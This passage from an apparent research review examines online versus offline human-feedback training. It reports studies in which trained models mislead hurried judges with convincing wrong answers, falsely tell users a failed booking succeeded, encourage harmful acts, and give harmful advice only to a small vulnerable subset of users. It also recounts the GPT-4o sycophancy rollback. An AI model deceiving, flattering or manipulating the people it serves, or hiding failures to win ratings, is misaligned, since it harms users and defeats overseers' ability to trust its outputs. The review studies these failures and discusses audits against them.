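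The exponential factor explains the apparent conflict with Xie and colleagues' example. The factor is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. Plain sampling is efficient when the penalty is strong, and their example, where it fails, has a weak penalty.

The greedy algorithm also collects feedback on more than recent behaviour, since the starting model writes the second response in every pair. That response always has a real chance of being preferred, because if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, even the worst response wins at least 27% of the time.

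*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* analyses the more common arrangement, in which the current policy writes both responses. The only loss it considers is the reward a developer would give up by choosing the reward model's top-ranked response. The total of this loss over all rounds stays below a fixed limit, however long training lasts. The proof assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the learner finds the exact best fit, and that the best response's reward always exceeds the others' by some minimum margin. If rewards lie between −B and B, the limit contains a factor of exp(8B/β), which is about 3,000 when B and β are both one and about 6 × 10³⁴ when B is one and β is 0.1.

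A simulation with six possible responses went much better than this limit suggests. With β between one third and one, the reward model almost always ranked the best response first well before the hundredth comparison. But the starting policy chose all six equally often, and the best response was clearly better than the second best. A language model has far more responses to choose from, and some good ones may be very rare.

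These proofs show that plain sampling can be enough, but they don't show that recent responses are more informative than old ones. Both papers also give strong guarantees when the comparisons use only the starting model's responses. The offline guarantee in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* doesn't contain the exponential penalty for letting the policy drift, because the comparisons come from the same distribution that the analysis uses to measure errors.

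### Recency and directed choice at scale

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested recent responses and directed choice in one experiment. They trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters on 200,000 prompts, covering subjects such as writing, coding and science, with one comparison per prompt. They kept 1,000 more prompts for tuning and another 1,000 for the final evaluation. The experiment had four arms:

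| Arm | Responses come from | Pair shown to the judge | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Initial policy | Random | After all comparisons |
| Periodic | Policy from the previous round | Random | Every 25,600 comparisons |
| Online | Current policy | Random two of sixteen | Every 64 comparisons |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Two of sixteen with the most disagreement | Every 64 comparisons |

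Earlier online algorithms improved for a while in these tests and then collapsed. Going back to a policy from before the collapse or lowering the learning rate helped, but both gave worse results than the final method. Asghari and colleagues instead added a small constant ε, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to the signal that trains the policy. For a response Y that the policy has written alongside Y′, the signal is

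P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

Suppose the reward model gives Y a 73% chance of winning. Without the nudge, training pushes Y up and Y′ down with equal weights of 0.23. With an illustrative ε of 0.01, the weights become 0.24 and 0.22, so training slightly favours the responses that the policy has just generated. Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents the collapse but do not explain why. It may counteract an effect that Tang and colleagues saw, in which even preferred responses became less probable.

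With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the information-directed arm matched the win rate of the offline arm with 200,000. The periodic and online arms also did much better than the offline arm. An online version without a reward model did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with the main online arm.

The paper's largest figure, a 1,000-fold saving in labels, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

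win rate = 1 − ½ (n/a)^(−b)

to the offline and information-directed results, where n is the number of comparisons and each arm has its own a and b. If both curves continue, one million directed comparisons will be worth a billion offline ones. This extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the number of comparisons in the experiment.

The result is also sensitive to the fit, because the saving grows as n raised to the power r − 1, where r is the ratio of the two b values. A saving of 10 at 20,000 comparisons and 1,000 at a million implies that r is about 2.2. If r were 1.9, the saving at a million would be about 340. Unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured, the 1,000-fold saving depends on both curves keeping their shape far beyond the data.

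In this experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback judged the responses in place of people. It scored both responses, and the preferred one was chosen at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. This simulated judge is much larger than the policy, so its preferences are probably hard to imitate. But unlike human judgments, its scores aren't affected by fatigue or shifting standards, and its choices follow exactly the formula that the reward models assume. The same judge also determined the final win rates, so the experiment does not show whether people would prefer the resulting policy.

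It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from recent responses and how much from directed choice. Asghari and colleagues conclude that each brings enormous gains, but they report the reduction in labels only for the two combined. Besides the age of their responses, the offline and online arms differ in how they train the policy. The offline arm trains on random pairs, while the online arm also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen responses and uses the nudge. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better policy training with the same information.

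The online and information-directed arms are easier to compare, because the main difference between them is which two of the sixteen responses the judge sees. The information-directed arm also has a more complex scoring head, but a similar change did not help the other arms. The information-directed arm did better, so choosing pairs of recent responses at random misses useful information.

None of the four arms applied directed choice to old responses. Asghari and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Dwaracherla and colleagues, in which choosing pairs by uncertainty significantly improved a reward model although the language model never changed. Directed choice can therefore help even without newer responses, at least in training the reward model. A developer who already collects comparisons on the current policy could add it without collecting more judgements, but would need more computation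 to generate extra candidates for each prompt and maintain an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty.

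## Does continued feedback correct the model or teach it to please its judges?

Leike and colleagues argue for online feedback because people who are still judging the policy can mark down an exploit that a frozen reward model would keep rewarding. This works only if people recognise the exploit as bad. If they like it, their new judgements reinforce it.

A learned score can be split into three parts:

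learned score = q(y) + b(y) + m(y)

Here q is the true quality of response y, b is the amount by which the judges overrate it, and m is the reward model's error in predicting the judges. New judgements of current behaviour reduce m but don't change b. Disagreement-based selection doesn't reduce b either, because the reward models tend to share it.

Suppose flattering answers are worse than plain ones, but judges prefer them 62% of the time, a score gap of 0.5. The policy starts with 1% flattery, the weight β on the KL penalty is 0.5, and the reward model predicts the judges perfectly. One round of training then multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7. If every round uses fresh labels and measures the KL penalty from the original model, flattery stays at 2.7% however many rounds follow. If each round uses equally fresh labels but measures the penalty from the previous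 round's policy, flattery rises to 7% after two rounds, 17% after three, 36% after four and 60% after five.

Offline labels also contain the judges' bias. Collecting them in advance helps mainly when the starting model rarely shows the behaviour that judges overrate, because few labels then record that preference.

Sycophancy is the best-known example of such a bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), Shapira and colleagues showed that RLHF amplifies sycophancy if the starting policy's responses that agree with the user already tend to receive higher rewards. A judge who knows the facts can reject an agreeable falsehood, and enough such judgements would lower its score, though more judgements from people who don't know the facts would not.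 *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* therefore goes too far in concluding that no amount of preference data can solve the problem.

### Copying as a correction and a fault

In the online summarisation runs of Ziegler and colleagues, feedback made summaries more accurate but also encouraged copying. Of 30 summaries checked from each dataset, the online policy got 26 right for Reddit posts and 29 for news articles, compared with six for the starting model. It did this largely by copying whole sentences from the source. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying.

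Labellers preferred the online policy's summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news, but accuracy alone does not explain this. A baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source beat the human-written summaries more often, in 97% and 89% of comparisons. It also beat the online policy, by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news. The baseline had no training on the labellers' judgements, so the online process did not create their preference for copied text.

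Offline collection might have avoided some of the copying. The starting model already copied occasionally, so labellers could reward this, but the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries, which suggests that it copied less. If so, less copying came with more false statements. The comparison also can't show whether slower quality control would have caught the labellers' habit of rewarding copying, because Scale AI was under the same demand for fast answers when it collected the offline labels.

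Changing the starting model had a clearer effect. When Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy on human-written summaries before applying human feedback, it copied whole sentences 6% of the time for Reddit posts, instead of 71%, and 30% of the time for news, instead of 98%. But only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate, and labellers still preferred the policy that copied more, choosing it in 80% of Reddit comparisons and 74% of news comparisons.

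### Convincing answers that are wrong

Copying is easy to see once someone looks for it, but other errors are hard for judges to find in the time they have. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied such errors in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Judges had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, judges had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests.

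One reward model for the reading task learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' responses. Another learned from human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
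|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise in acceptance. In the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

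These rewards were all in place before training began, so collecting feedback in advance did not prevent the problem. New labels from the same hurried judges probably would not have solved it either, since those judges accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers in the reading task. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the policy for answers that were actually correct, it got more answers right, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

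Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, question whether this was a realistic test of RLHF. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages. Under these conditions, the policy can't learn to answer correctly and the reward model can't check its answers, so training can improve little except how persuasive the argument sounds. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because human judges face it too.

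Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, full passages and a newer language model. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original study. The policy also no longer raised its reward at the expense of accuracy. They then kept the newer language model but cut the policy's passages again and withheld the passages from the reward model. Accuracy fell to near chance, but the policy still did not exploit the reward model, so the cut passages alone don't explain the original result.

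The replication covered one of the three settings and used no human judges. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with around 30% of the problem descriptions cut short. The original human study still shows that people found the trained policies' errors harder to catch, but its figures don't reliably show how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they think there is more practical reason for concern when the feedback comes from a product's users.

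### When users are the judges

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested repeated training on user ratings. In each round, language models playing the users talked to the latest policy and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The policy then trained directly on this batch of feedback, without a separate reward model, before the next round.

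In one scenario, a user asks a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so the policy learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted approval for violence, theft or drug use, and the policy learned to encourage them. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had safety training and behaved well in nearly all scenarios, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

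Offline collection would be most likely to help in this case. The starting model rarely wrote harmful replies, so users would have had few to reward. Each round of training could make such replies more common, giving users more of them to reward in the next round. But Williams and colleagues did not run an offline comparison. With offline collection, users could still have rewarded mild agreement in the starting model's replies, and a reward model trained on those ratings might have scored stronger agreement even higher.

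In the therapy scenario, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful advice and gave them distinguishing character traits. The policy learned to give harmful advice to those users and behave properly with everyone else. Ratings from the other 98% could not correct this, because those users never saw the behaviour. A developer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations with such a policy has a 13% chance of seeing none with the vulnerable 2%.

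Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no effect from the training. Mixing safety data into each round improved benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking scenario the policy stopped falsely telling users that bookings had succeeded and started to talk them out of booking.

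Leike and colleagues distinguish exploiting an inaccurate reward function from interfering with the process that produces the reward, which includes human feedback. A better reward model can in principle fix the first problem, but the second may require protecting the feedback. A chatbot that hides a failed booking to get a good rating is an example of the second problem, because the rating is already wrong when the developer receives it.

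The experiments have important limits. Williams and colleagues simulated users who would reward harm, and they acknowledge that one of their scenarios was unrealistic. They also consider paid annotators harder to exploit, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its response. Annotators are easier to exploit when they hold the conversations themselves, as they did for Bai and colleagues.

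### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. An added signal can reverse what a policy learns even when it has less weight than the main signal. Suppose the main signal scores flattery one point below a candid answer, while user ratings score it two points above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, flattery scores 0.4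 points lower overall, but with a 60/40 split it scores 0.2 points higher.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not measure the effect of user ratings separately. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

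OpenAI did not say whether new ratings arrived during the training run, so it is unclear whether this was online feedback in the sense used here. Collecting the ratings offline probably would not have avoided the problem, because stored ratings would have reflected the same preference for agreeable answers. Giving the ratings less weight might have avoided it.

Continued feedback helped to expose the update's fault, but only after the public release. Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results were good, so OpenAI launched the update, even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy. After the full release, two days of monitoring, including further user feedback, convinced it that something was wrong.

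### Standards that move with the policy

Even careful judges may not apply the same standard in every round. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's numerical feedback depended on the policy they were watching. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), the researchers tested this by showing people good, average and bad policies. A trainer may praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement, then criticise the same action once the agent can do better.

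Grading relative to current behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake, because people who do so are estimating something close to the advantage in the policy gradient, which also measures a response against the policy's average. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH on this idea and used it to teach a robot several behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to agents that learn from raw images in Minecraft.

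The trouble starts when developers pool these scores as though they shared one scale. Suppose judges score each response by how far its quality lies above or below the policy's current average:

| Response | Round | True quality | Policy's average | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 7 | +1 |

Each score is useful for updating the policy in its own round. But a reward model trained on all four as absolute scores learns that A is better than C, although C is two points better, and that A is as good as D. Ziegler and colleagues saw ratings drift this way when they tried a scale from 1 to 10, because labellers adjusted to the changing policy. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could drift too, because they also score single responses.

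Offline collection avoids most of this drift if people judge one policy's responses over a short period. With online or batched feedback, comparing two responses removes any shift that affects both equally. But if judges prefer B to A in round 1 and D to C in round 4, those choices don't show how A and B compare with C and D, because adding ten points to the scores of both C and D would fit the judgements equally well. The reward model has to infer this from features that the responses share, or developers can ask people to compare A with C directly.

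Developers who need scores can repeat a few anchor items in every round. If response A appears again in round 4, its score falls from +1 to −3. Adding the four-point difference to the other scores from that round gives C +3 and D +5, which restores the right order. This works only if the judges' standard has moved by the same amount for every response. If they have also begun to care more about length, some comparisons will change as well. Anchors also can't reveal a constant bias, such as a preference for copied summaries that labellers held from the first day to the last, because it wouldn't change the anchors' scores between rounds.

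Detecting a constant bias requires an audit by people who have something the ordinary judges lacked, such as more time, the full source or a complete set of tests. The audit can be small. Suppose auditors identify 100 wrong answers from the starting policy and 100 from the trained one, and ordinary judges had accepted 47 of the first group and 70 of the second. The difference of 23 percentage points has a standard error of about seven, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A quick look at a few examples may not be enough, because convincing errors can mislead developers too, as Wen and colleagues point out.

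Asking judges a different question may also help. Ziegler and colleagues suggest having people describe a summary's problems or propose a correction, since two judges who disagree about which problem matters most may still agree that both exist. Leike and colleagues propose training other AI systems to help the judge, for instance by summarising a novel's plot and checking its grammar. They leave open whether the assistants' errors would accumulate.

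An audit also has to be able to change a decision. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches when qualitative evidence points to problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if tests with users look good.
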